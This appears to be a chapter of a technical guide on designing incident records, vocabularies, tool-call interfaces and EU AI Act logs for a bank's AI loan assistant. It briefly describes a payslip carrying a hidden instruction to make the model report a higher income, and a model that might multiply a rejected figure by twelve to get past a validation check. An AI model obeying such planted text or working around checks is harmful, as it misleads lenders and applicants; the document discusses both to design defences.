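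Errors also arise when someone maps one organisation's data elements onto another's. The National Academies' guidance on a freight data dictionary gives the example of two sources that describe commodity movements, one in dollars and the other in tons or containers. These units measure different quantities. A ton of telephones is worth far more than a ton of gravel, so an analyst who applies one average price per ton will get the value of both wrong. In ISO/IEC 11179 terms, the sources share an object class but differ in the property. Comparing the concepts would reveal this difference, which comparing column names might miss. The National Academies also warn of differences in classification, timing and method, so even "origin" and "destination" need care.

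The bank would have the same problem if it pooled incident data with other banks. "Applicants affected" could mean the 4,000 with wrong income figures or the 180 who received wrong decisions. Agreeing to report a whole number would not settle which group to count.

### A small core or a large set

Making more elements compulsory lets investigators learn more but requires everyone to supply more data. NHTSA chose a small core of 15 elements that every car with a recorder must store, according to its *Event Data Recorders* (2024). A second table lists 30 more. Manufacturers may omit most of these, but if they record one, they must store it in the prescribed form.

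The law does not require manufacturers to install a recorder, yet NHTSA estimates that 99.5% of model year 2021 light vehicles have one that complies with the rule. The small core explains little of this adoption, because about 92% of model year 2010 vehicles already had some recording capability before the rule took full effect, but it probably avoided driving manufacturers away. When NHTSA later asked for longer recordings, an industry association warned that the original deadline might lead some manufacturers to disable the recorders. Road-safety advocates replied that the change needed little more than software and some memory, but NHTSA postponed the deadline.

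The argument against a small core is that nobody can later record what it left out. After accidents involving two Boeing 737s, investigators could not determine a probable cause because the flight recorders held too little data about the aircraft's motion and control surfaces. The FAA responded by requiring "all parameters that can cost-effectively be collected". One manufacturer objected that the list seemed to suit a particular type of aircraft, and another estimated that the modifications would cost $100,000 per aircraft. A third proposed recording either the pilot's control input or the position of the control surface, and calculating the other. The FAA refused because investigators had found that calculated values depended on too many variables to establish a cause.

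Car crash recorders had a similar gap, but in the duration of the recording. NHTSA first proposed eight seconds of data before the crash, then reduced this to five after public comments. A Virginia Tech study later found that five seconds missed the start of evasive steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of road departures. To capture the driver's actions in 90% of cases, a recorder needed 12.3 seconds for rear-end crashes and up to 18.6 for intersection crashes. NHTSA now requires twenty seconds, but under the revised timetable larger manufacturers don't have to meet this requirement in all new cars with recorders until September 2031, 25 years after the original rule.

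These cases favour a large set, but only for data that a machine records. Once engineers have installed a flight recorder, storing 90 parameters takes none of the pilot's time. A clerk would need a long time to fill in a form with 90 questions, and would leave many answers blank or guess them. So the bank can log many elements, as far as applicants' privacy allows, but it should ask people to fill in only a short part of each report by hand. Software can copy the model version and the affected applications into the report from the log.

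NHTSA's conditional table is a better model than free extensions for elements outside the core. ISO/IEC acknowledges that extensions make a registry more useful but can make it harder to exchange data with others. Fixing the form of optional elements in advance avoids much of that difficulty, provided the form is fixed completely. For three kinds of acceleration, the US rules let the manufacturer choose the range, accuracy and resolution, so two makers' figures may not be comparable. The bank could register its optional elements with full definitions from the start, and move one into the core when investigators repeatedly have to ask for it.

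## Choosing and testing a vocabulary

Software can check an income or a date against its permitted range. Other fields, such as the cause of an incident or the type of harm, are described in words, and people choose different words. One clerk might file the loan error under "wrong income" and another under "interface fault". Both are accurate, but anyone who searches for one will miss reports filed under the other. The bank needs an agreed vocabulary for these fields, and it has to test whether people use it in the same way.

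### From glossary to ontology

Vocabularies come in four common kinds, which differ mainly in how much software can do with them.

A glossary is a list of terms with definitions. Software can do little more with it than show the definition beside the term. A controlled vocabulary is a closed list of terms, each with one definition, and people filling in a field must choose from it. Software can then reject an unlisted term such as "wrong income" and count how often people chose "data error". A taxonomy arranges the terms in levels, for example "changed unit" under "data error", so a search for data errors also finds changed units. An ontology adds other relations between terms, expressed in formal logic, so software can derive facts that nobody entered and detect entries that contradict each other.

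The word "taxonomy" is also used more loosely than this. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) uses it for any structured analysis of incidents.

Suppose the bank's ontology contains the relation "rests on" and a rule that if A rests on B and B rests on C, then A rests on C. The log for one application records that the draft rests on the score, the score on the income figure, and the income figure on a reply from the file service. Software can infer that the draft rests on that reply, although no entry records this directly. Once an engineer marks every reply since 1 March as faulty, a single query returns all 4,000 drafts that the bank must check. A taxonomy could not support this query, because a draft is not a kind of reply.

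A consistency check needs two more rules in the ontology: no figure is both monthly and yearly, and any income that the scoring service receives is yearly. Suppose the log labels the 3,000 "euros per month" and also shows that the scoring service received it. The figure is then monthly according to its label and yearly according to the second rule, so the software reports a contradiction. A person still has to find out which statement is false.

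On the real 1 March, this check would have missed the problem because the file service's reply contained no unit. Ontology software normally treats a missing fact as unknown, not as an error, so it would have found no contradiction. It would have inferred that the 3,000 was a yearly figure because the scoring service had received it. The bank therefore has to write its constraint on figures without a unit as a separate validation rule. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) has a language for such rules, called SHACL.

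### Vocabularies that already exist

ISO/IEC 22989, first published in 2022, is essentially a glossary of AI terms. It is useful in a vendor contract because both sides can refer to the same definitions. Some are very broad, however. The standard defines an "AI agent" as roughly any automated entity that senses its environment and acts to achieve its goals, which covers far more than a language model with tools.

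W3C's PROV, a standard since 2013, is an ontology for recording who did what with which data. Its three basic classes are entities (such as an income record), activities (such as a tool call) and agents. In PROV's terms, the scoring call "used" the income figure and "generated" the score. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility for an activity, so the clerk is one. A bank that adopts PROV should warn its engineers that "agent" has this meaning. PROV also has no rule that derivation carries over from step to step, so the bank would have to add the "rests on" rule itself.

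The AI Risk Ontology (AIRO), which Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis published in 2022, links each risk to its source, its consequences, its impact on people and the measures that control it. It suits the hazard analysis better than the log. Its designers worked from a draft of the EU AI Act, so users should compare its terms with the final text of 2024. The Data Privacy Vocabulary, from a W3C community group, describes how organisations use personal data, including the purpose and the recipients. Version 2 came out in 2024, and an extension adds terms for AI techniques, capabilities and risks. The vocabulary is not a formal W3C standard, but it suits the bank because every loan file contains personal data.

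None of these was designed mainly for sorting incidents. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a public collection of reported incidents, has three taxonomies for that purpose, according to its *List of taxonomies*.

The *Goals, Methods, and Failures* (GMF) taxonomy classifies the technical causes of AI incidents. Pittaras and McGregor designed it for public reports (*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, 2022). Outsiders can seldom establish a cause from these reports, so annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential". In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were "potential".

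The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University distinguishes tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm, such as a violation of privacy. CSET's *Adding Structure to AI Harm* argues that data on tangible harm are more consistent because people can observe the harm.

The third taxonomy comes from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a collection of risks from the literature, and has two parts. The causal part classifies a risk by who or what caused it, whether it was caused on purpose, and whether it arose before or after deployment. The domain part sorts risks by type. The table shows one plausible coding of the loan case in each taxonomy.

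| Scheme | Code for the loan case | Where coders might differ |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Cause: changed unit in the input, "known" | Was there a technical failure at all, when every component worked? |
| CSET | Financial loss; a person acted on the system's suggestion | Is a refused loan an observable loss? |
| MIT causal | Unintentional, after deployment | Was the cause the AI, a human or "other"? |
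| MIT domain | Lack of capability or robustness | Would "false or misleading information" fit better? |

The loan case can have both a GMF cause and a CSET harm because filling in one field doesn't restrict the other. But if one authority's legal definition of a reportable incident covers the loan case and another's does not, the bank can't settle the matter by recording both answers, because it either has to file a report or it doesn't. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that conflicting definitions must eventually be reconciled, whereas several taxonomies can usefully exist side by side.

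AIID hosts several taxonomies because, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, it assumes that reasonable people may classify the same incident differently. AIID's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* invited readers to write their own. None of the hosted taxonomies covers every entry. Paeth and colleagues counted 214 incidents with CSET codes and 188 with GMF codes when the database held more than 750. One reason is scope, since GMF explains technical failures and so doesn't apply to a deepfake that works as its maker intended. Another is probably labour, since CSET had two annotators classify each incident independently before peer review, according to AIID's *CSETv1 Charts*.

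A language model can label incidents much faster than people can. One produced the MIT labels in the AI Incident Database (AIID), which cover 988 incidents in the 2026 copy of the database's *MIT* page. The MIT AI Risk Initiative also runs a separate tracker, for which a language model has classified every AIID incident.

### Testing whether people agree

Two people can test a vocabulary by independently coding the same reports and counting how often their codes match. The raw count overstates their agreement, because some codes would match even if both people chose at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement.

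Suppose two of the bank's engineers code 100 reports as either "data error" or "model error", each uses both codes 50 times, and they agree on 70 reports. If each had chosen at random in the same proportions, both would have written "data error" on about 25 reports and "model error" on another 25, so chance alone would give 50 agreements. That leaves 50 reports on which they could have done better than chance, and they did so on 20:

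kappa = (70 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.4

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By a common rule of thumb, 0.4 is only "fair". An estimate of 0.4 from 100 reports is also imprecise, because its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.22 to 0.58.

Correcting for chance agreement matters most when one code dominates. Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels on AIID, 958 are "post-deployment". Two coders who assigned that label at random to 97% of incidents would still agree about 94% of the time, with a kappa of zero. Timing is a sensible way to sort risks, but it adds little to an incident report because most incidents involve a system already in use.

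Measured agreement varies a lot. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 incidents involving children and tested agreement on 150 of them. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.73 for categories of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. By Krippendorff's convention, firm conclusions need more than 0.80, so they treat every finding that depends on the failure codes as provisional.

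Causes may be harder to code than harms because a news report usually describes who suffered but leaves the reader to guess what went wrong. Better records could make causes easier to code. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers coded the root causes of production incidents with a kappa of 0.89. They used only four categories and a rulebook refined in a pilot round, so the high agreement can't be attributed to the records alone. The sample was also small, at 31 incidents.

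Language models now classify text about as well as people on some tasks. Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, had Claude Opus 5.5 code 9,001 incidents. On a sample of 100, its kappa with a human coder was 0.92. Its agreement with a second, smaller model was 0.88 to 0.90 on the type of risk, but as low as 0.66 on who had deployed the system. In *Unmitigated?* (2026), coders decided whether passages in company documents acknowledged any risk. Kappa was 0.64 to 0.88 between model and human, compared with 0.43 to 0.72 between humans.

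In other studies, people agreed with each other more than with a model. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers judged whether a model had correctly identified the work tasks in each incident. Their kappa with each other was 0.89, and the model's kappa with their agreed answers was 0.76 before they refined its instructions. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024) tested ChatGPT on labelling security incidents. The average overlap was 0.71 between different people's labels and about 0.55 between ChatGPT's labels and theirs, without a correction for chance.

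The MIT tracker's reliability is less clear. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* reports that its classifier agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published. The Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* reports that a systematic validation study is still incomplete. Mylius's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025) reported earlier spot checks, which suggested that around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

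A high kappa shows only that coders agree with each other. If both engineers misunderstand "data error" in the same way, they will agree and both be wrong. This is a particular worry with two models from the same company, like those of Allmendinger and colleagues, because they may share mistakes. People may also be more likely to accept a model's answer if they see it before giving their own. The bank should have its engineers code independently, and let a model help only after comparing the model's codes with theirs.

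The bank may have trouble finding test reports because CSET's charts list only seven incidents in finance and insurance. It would have to write many of its own.

### How vocabularies fail

Overlapping categories are the easiest problem to find, provided someone calculates agreement for each category. *AI Ethics Issues in Real World* (2022) reports a high average alpha of 0.94, but only 0.43 for "AI recruitment". One coder had placed dismissals by AI there, and the other had placed them under "AI supervision". An extra sentence in the definitions would have settled it. Jiao and colleagues had a disagreement that was harder to resolve, over whether a use was improper or malicious. No definition can fully settle that if the reports don't show what the user intended.

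Merging categories would raise agreement between coders but could change the findings. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had warned US investors about the type of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents. With 24 types, half of the incidents belonged to a type that the company had never disclosed. The share fell to 42% with MIT's seven broad domains, and to 26% when any disclosed AI harm counted as a match. If the bank merged "changed unit" into "data error", its coders would disagree less, but nobody could count how often units had changed.

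Other vocabularies fail because they go out of date. The usual sign is a growing share of incidents filed under "other". *When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) extended an existing taxonomy of the measures people take after AI incidents. About 40% of its 23,994 labels fell into the new subcategories. Under the old list, coders would have had to put those measures under "other" or in a category that didn't fit.

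Categories tied to a particular technology go out of date especially fast. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a method-based taxonomy from before the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Under that taxonomy, most incidents would now fall under "other". Adding a "transformer" category would not help for long, because it would fill up just as quickly and be no more informative. A category such as "sent a wrong value to a tool" should last longer, because it describes what happened regardless of the model's architecture.

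Revising the list would fix this but make it hard to compare incidents over time. AIID's MIT labels still use 23 subdomains, while Allmendinger and colleagues use 24. The tracker's harm scale began with ten categories and now has 13, including psychological harm. If nobody recoded the older incidents, a chart of psychological harm would start at zero and then jump, even if such harm had not become more common.

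Mylius mentions recoding old data as a major advantage of language models, and it would be cheaper than hiring annotators again. However, his tool called the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so the model doing the coding could change between runs even if the taxonomy stayed the same. The bank should store with every code the edition of the vocabulary and the person or exact model version that chose the code. After each revision, it could recode a fixed set of 100 old reports under both editions to show how much of an apparent trend comes from the new vocabulary.

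### Why a report also needs free text

An event can be recoded only if somebody kept a description of it. If the bank had stored only "data error" for the loan case, nobody could later move it to a new category called "changed unit". GMF's annotators link each label to passages in the reports and add a comment with their reasons. Mylius's tool stores a short justification for every decision so that a person can investigate mistakes. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes a common format in which a summary of up to 250 words accompanies the coded fields.

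Free text is hard to count, may contain private details about applicants, and can include opinions that mislead a coder. Mylius found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong severity ratings, so his tool rates severity from structured facts alone. The bank could use two text fields, one for what happened and one for what the writer thinks caused it. In the first field, the clerk who noticed the error on 15 March might write that an applicant's yearly income looked like a month's pay. This detail would show an engineer where to look, and a list of causes drawn up beforehand would probably not have included it.

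## Specifying the interfaces

The bank now has definitions for its fields and agreed words for its reports, but most of what the log will hold arrives through the assistant's interfaces. For each interface, the bank has to write down what the two sides may expect of each other. Engineers call this an interface contract, and it helps to write it in four layers:

- Form covers the fields of a message and their types.
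- Meaning covers what the values stand for, including their units, and the preconditions that must hold before a request makes sense.
- Authority covers who may request what, and on whose behalf.
- Failure covers errors, timeouts and repeated requests, and how to reverse an action.

| Interface | Form | Meaning | Authority | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Instructions, file and tool definitions in; a draft or a tool call out | What each instruction and tool description asks for | The bank may send the vendor applicants' data for loan decisions only | No reply: try once more, then give the application to a clerk |
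| File service | Application number in; record out | Income is gross, in euros per year | The assistant may read the file of the current application and change nothing | Missing file or unit: stop and tell a clerk |
| Scoring service | Figure Records in; score out | The score is valid only for yearly income | The assistant may request a score for the current applicant | A repeated request returns the first score |
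| Clerk's screen | Draft and figures out; "confirm" or "reject" in | "Confirm" means that the clerk has checked the figures | Only the clerk assigned to the application may confirm | A clerk can reopen a confirmed decision |

The change on 1 March affected one cell of this table, the meaning of the file service's record. A number still arrived in the right field, the assistant still had permission to read it, and nothing timed out. A contract with only a schema and a password would not have covered the change.

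### How a model calls a tool

The model never contacts the scoring service itself. A tool call goes like this:

1. Description: the bank's software puts a definition of the scoring tool into the model's input. The definition has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema for the arguments, which are the values that the tool needs.
2. Generation: the model writes the tool's name and the arguments as structured text. Nothing has happened outside the model yet.
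3. Validation: the software compares the arguments with the schema and checks whether the assistant may make this request.
4. Execution: the software sends the request to the scoring service, using a credential that the model doesn't see.
5. Result: the software adds the reply to the model's input and calls the model again.

Descriptions and results both reach the model as text, so whoever writes them can influence its next output. For example, an applicant could hide an instruction in a payslip to report a higher income. This is one reason validation should be done in ordinary software, where such an instruction has no effect.

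### The Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardises how an AI system finds and calls tools. A program that offers tools is a server, and the program that acts for the model is a client. The client requests a list of tools with their names, descriptions and schemas, then sends calls in a fixed format. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the current specification, requires servers to validate all inputs and to return structured results that match any output schema they publish, but only recommends that clients check those results. The bank should make this check compulsory, because its software is the client that accepted the monthly incomes.

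Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, in 2025 (Model Context Protocol, *21 posts tagged mcp*). The current version, 2026-07-28, is named after its release date. The project plans to release the next version on 30 March 2027, according to its roadmap (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

The July version removed sessions, so a server no longer has to store data about a client between calls. In its announcement, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) advised servers that need continuity to give the model an identifier to pass back in later calls. The project found that this works better than hidden session data because the model can see the identifier and use it across tools. However, the model can also miscopy it. If the model writes file 8814 instead of 8841, the file service will return a complete and correct record of the wrong person. The bank's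 software already tracks which application is open, so it should reject a request for any other file.

Agent2Agent (A2A) standardises how one agent hands a task to another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) traces the protocol from its launch by Google in April 2025, through its donation to the Linux Foundation, to the first stable version, 1.0, in March 2026. That version added signed cards, which let an agent verify another's identity. A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation in August 2026, so both protocols now have the same governing body.

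The loan assistant doesn't delegate to other agents, so it doesn't need A2A. If the bank later had another firm's agent check payslips, A2A would cover the task and the result. It would not cover the tools that agent used, as the Agentic AI Foundation points out, so the bank would have to secure access to records of that tool use by contract.

### The income request

Neither protocol can supply the meaning of a field. Suppose the scoring service had published this schema, written in JSON Schema, the language that MCP uses:

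```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "income": { "type": "number" }
  },
  "required": ["income"]
}
```

An income field defined only as a number accepts 36,000, 3,000 and minus 5. Adding a description such as "gross income, euros per year" would help a programmer and perhaps the model, but validation software ignores descriptions. MCP's own documentation has an example of this problem. One of its sample weather tools returns "72°F" as text, while another declares the temperature as a number and mentions Celsius only in the description. If the second tool returned 72, the result would pass validation, even though no city has ever reached 72°C.

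A better schema makes the unit part of the data, next to the other three fields of the Figure Record:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "annual_gross_income": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "value": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 10000000 },
        "unit": { "const": "EUR/year" },
        "source": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 },
        "schema_version": { "type": "string", "minLength": 1 }
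      },
      "required": ["value", "unit", "source", "schema_version"],
      "additionalProperties": false
    }
  },
  "required": ["annual_gross_income"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The keyword "const" permits a single value. A request with 3,000 and "EUR/month" fails, and so does a request without a unit. A request with 3,000 and "EUR/year" correctly passes, because some applicants do have incomes that low. The application then goes to a clerk because 3,000 is below the data dictionary's lower limit of 12,000.

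This schema works only if ordinary software copies the unit from the file service's reply. If the model fills in the unit, the schema may do more harm than good. *NoisyToolBench*, a study summarised in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), found that models tend to invent a plausible value for a missing required argument instead of asking for it. On 1 March the reply had no unit, and the most plausible unit was "EUR/year".

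### Valid form, false content

Many developers prevent malformed tool calls with constrained decoding. A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary before each choice. In constrained decoding, a program sets the probability of every token that would break the tool's schema to zero and scales up the rest. The output always fits the schema unless generation is cut off early.

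Suppose each unit is one token, and a model that has read a record of monthly income assigns 90% probability to "EUR/month" and 10% to "EUR/year". The corrected schema forbids "EUR/month", so the program removes it and scales "EUR/year" up to 100%. The resulting call is valid but labels the monthly income as yearly. Without the constraint, the model would probably have written "EUR/month", and validation would have stopped the request. When a model has to report a unit, its schema should therefore also permit unacceptable units and "not stated", and ordinary software should reject them afterwards.

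The constraint doesn't affect the choice between the values 3,000 and 36,000, because both are whole numbers within the range. Similarly, *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) tested small models that could only output a name from a list of existing tools. This stopped them from inventing tools, but they could still pick the wrong one.

### How often tool calls go wrong

*Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sorts faulty tool calls by where software can detect them. A schema check catches an invented tool, an undeclared or missing argument, and a value of the wrong type or outside its range. The software needs a separate check to catch a well-formed call to a real tool that the system had not made available at that moment. If a model confuses two tools with similar arguments, the call may pass both checks. The 3,000 fits none of these classes,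 because the model called the right tool with the right argument, and the value had a permitted type and size.

Wrong values are a common error in tests. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) broke down the errors of many models on a range of tool-calling tasks. The open model watt-tool-70B, which is specialised in calling tools, got 91.20% of calls fully correct and gave a wrong value in 4.12%, so wrong values made up nearly half of its errors. At that rate, about 16 of the bank's 400 daily applications would have a wrong value in the scoring request. The bank's rate should be lower because copying an income is easier than many benchmark tasks, but most of the remaining errors would pass a schema check.

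Studies disagree about how much of a problem type errors still are. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* found them in most models. *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) found them rarer than wrong tool names and redundant calls in every model tested, and concludes that the main difficulty has moved from syntax to meaning. The specialised models did badly on tool names, and two of them got more than 30% wrong. The two studies set different tasks, which may explain the disagreement. The disagreement matters little to a bank that uses constrained decoding, which prevents type errors but not wrong values.

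Errors that produce a message are easy to count. *The Tool Decathlon* (2025) counted wrong tool names and errors during execution, and found that most models completed fewer tasks when they made more of these errors. A team that monitors this count will learn something about how well the model uses its tools, but the count would have stayed at zero throughout the loan incident because no error message was produced.

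### When one party reads the description

Rewriting a tool's description may change how a model behaves, because the description is part of the model's input. Conventional programs aren't affected by changes to the documentation of the services they use.

*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models called a tool under three wordings of the same description. On graph tasks, Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of runs. Llama-3.1-8B varied less, at 79%, 87% and 87%. Moving the description to the system prompt changed each model's highest call rate by 24 to 51 percentage points.

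The prompt around the description mattered too. With the larger Qwen2.5 72B, the call rate on graphs differed by 99 percentage points between the most and least favourable wordings of the prompt. The difference disappeared when the experimenters removed the clause about output format and ended every wording with the same sentence. These are small or fairly old models, and current frontier models may be less sensitive to wording. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) had already found models' tool preferences unreliable by making descriptions longer, shorter, more formal or more casual without changing the tools.

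None of these edits changes a schema, so every schema check would still pass. For the loan assistant, the danger is that the model skips the scoring call and writes a draft anyway, so ordinary software should refuse any draft without a score. The bank should also treat the description as part of the contract, with the same change control as a field, and run test applications after each edit. These tests would easily catch a fall from 92% to 45% but, like the nightly tests of the model, could miss a small one.

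Many published tool descriptions are poor. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) examined 10,831 MCP servers for 18 kinds of defect. It found repeated tool names in 73% of them, and thousands gave a parameter the wrong meaning or did not describe what a tool returns. The study also altered descriptions to measure how models' behaviour changed. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) examined reported bugs and found 16 in which developers had declared or registered a tool wrongly, for example with a faulty schema. That is a small number, but a wrong parameter meaning may go unreported because nothing crashes.

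### Who may ask, and for whom

The file service must check more than whether a request comes from the loan assistant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorisation, which determines whether to allow it. The paper ranks the parties in descending order of authority: the human user, the deployer, the main agent, any sub-agents and the tool.

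Suppose a clerk is allowed to see only her own branch's files, but the assistant's credential opens every file in the bank. If she asks the assistant about an applicant at another branch, the file service accepts the assistant's credential and returns the record. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which an intermediary uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The remedy is to send both identities with each request, such as "loan assistant, for clerk 17", and allow only what both are permitted to do. Surapani and colleagues want this decision made at every tool call instead of once when the agent starts.

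MCP doesn't fully provide for this yet. According to the project's roadmap, its authorisation rules are designed for a person who gives consent in a browser, but the caller may be an agent acting for someone who isn't present. Existing servers often rely on pasted keys and long-lived credentials instead. MCP tools can also carry labels such as "read-only", but a server can claim to be read-only and delete files anyway, as the project warns in a post on these annotations (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The bank should enforce read-only access at the file service by giving the assistant a credential that can't be used to change files.

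A clerk's click to approve an action can also mean several things. The Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post introducing the candidate for the July version shows a server that pauses to ask "Delete 3 files?" and accepts yes or no. The file names are in a separate, encoded field. A record that the user answered yes would not establish which files the user had in mind.

OAuth, a widely used standard for delegated access, allows stricter control. An authorisation server issues each permission as a grant, which the agent presents in a token that the receiving service can verify. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives a hypothetical example of an agent that emails documents. Before each email is sent, the firm's policy requires a signed-in person to approve a grant that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment. One email has such a grant. For another, the agent's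 log holds only a confirmation from its chat window, and the authorisation server has no matching grant. The second email breaks the policy even if the user intended to send it.

The loan assistant could work the same way. When the clerk confirms a draft, the authorisation server would issue a grant for one action, such as refusing application 8841, and tie it to the hash of that draft. The system that records decisions would recompute the hash and would not act if anyone had changed the draft since. A confirmation stored by the assistant's own software doesn't offer this protection and is weaker evidence for an auditor. The clerks would have no extra work, because they already confirm each draft separately. But they could still approve a wrong refusal after a hasty look, and the grant for it would be valid.

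The standards behind this are unfinished. Zhao draws on *draft-ietf-wimse-aims-00*, a working-group draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. Under this draft, confirmations in an agent's interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and must be tied to a grant. The draft creates no legal duty. It lets each deployer decide which actions need a person's approval, so the rule about recipients and attachments comes from the firm's policy. NIST, the US standards institute, had two related documents out as initial public drafts in September 2026. AI 300-1 covers the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, while AI 200-2 covers evaluation. Neither covers the identity of agents.

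### Errors, repeats and reversal

If the scoring service doesn't respond within ten seconds, the assistant's software can't detect whether the request or the reply was lost. Sending the request again is harmless if the service only calculates a score, but it could hurt the applicant if each request also leaves a credit enquiry that other lenders can see.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. MCP lets a server label a tool as idempotent, and clients should otherwise assume that it isn't. TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, a newsletter article, quotes May 2026 guidance from the US National Security Agency that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency. Message numbers don't help in recognising repeats, because MCP requires the client to retry under a new number when a server has asked for more input.

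The bank therefore needs to include its own key in each scoring request. The scoring service stores the key with the score and returns the same score if it receives that key again. Software should derive the key from the application and the figures, so that the service also catches needless repeat calls by the model. Redundant calls reached 23.06% for one older Gemini model in *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*.

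The contract must also specify who receives each error message. MCP recommends passing errors such as "value out of range" to the model, so that it can correct the call and try again. This is sensible for a date in the wrong format. But if the check rejects an income of 3,000, a model might multiply it by twelve to get past the check, which would be a serious error unless the figure was monthly. Errors about an applicant's figures should therefore go to a clerk.

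It also helps to give different kinds of refusal different errors. The documentation of an A2A software library on pkg.go.dev lists separate errors for a caller without valid credentials, a caller without permission and an unsupported protocol version. An engineer would renew the credential in the first case and update the software in the last, but permission may have been withheld for a good reason, and the software should not try to get around that.

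Whether an action can be reversed depends on how far it has gone. The assistant can discard a draft without consequences, but a refusal letter can't be recalled once it is sent. The contract for the clerk's screen therefore needs a "reopen" request that names the original application, keeps the first decision on record and starts a new run with corrected figures. On 15 March the bank would have to send that request 180 times. It should test beforehand that reopening an application doesn't create a second credit enquiry.

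## What law and standards require of logs

A log can contain only the facts that the interfaces pass to it. The law determines some of what the bank must record and how long it must keep those records. The main law in the loan case is the EU AI Act, which has rules on logs, documentation, access by authorities and explanations to affected people. The Act lists required log contents for only one kind of system, which does not include loan assistants.

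### When the duties apply

The Act's logging duties cover only "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Article 6 exempts some listed systems that only prepare a human assessment, but not those that profile people. EU law treats judging someone's finances from personal data as profiling, so the bank should assume that its assistant is high-risk even if its clerk makes the decision.

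The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and published in the Official Journal of the European Union. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, quotes the lawmakers' reasons, which include "the delayed availability of standards".

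The new Article 113 postpones Sections 1, 2 and 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Section 1 contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk, and Sections 2 and 3 contain the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. The only part of Section 1 not postponed is Article 6(5), on the Commission's guidelines for classification. Some accounts of the postponement mention only Sections 2 and 3.

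The loan incident of March 2028 falls after the first date, but whether the Act applies also depends on when the assistant entered service. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in service on 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A bank that launched the assistant in November 2027 might therefore not have to keep any of these records in March 2028, while a bank that launched it in January 2028 would have to keep them all. Moving to a new model could count as a significant change. The new income unit probably would not, because nobody altered the assistant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of when they entered service.

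### What the log must be good for

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events". According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, the log must cover events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification;
- helping the provider with post-market monitoring, which means checking how the system performs once it is in use;
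- letting the deployer monitor the system's operation.

The wording of Article 12 leaves it unclear whether a log with the bare entry "income: 3000" would comply. The bank could argue that it would, since the log as a whole showed the overnight drop in incomes. A supervisor could reply that no single entry revealed a risk.

The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces. For these systems, the log must include at least the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act's list doesn't require the software version or input that produced no match, so an investigator might be unable to find out why the system missed somebody. A similar list for the loan assistant would probably cover the time, the file service, the application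 and the clerk, but not the unit.

For all other systems, the Act gives no specific guidance on which data to record, according to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* guide, so readers can derive very different minimums from it. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that recording inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from poor delegation or oversight. On this view, the bank would also have to record how the clerk checked each draft. That goes further than the wording of Article 12, which mentions human verification only for biometric systems. But it fits the third purpose, because a bank that doesn't know how long clerks spend on a draft can hardly monitor whether their checks work.

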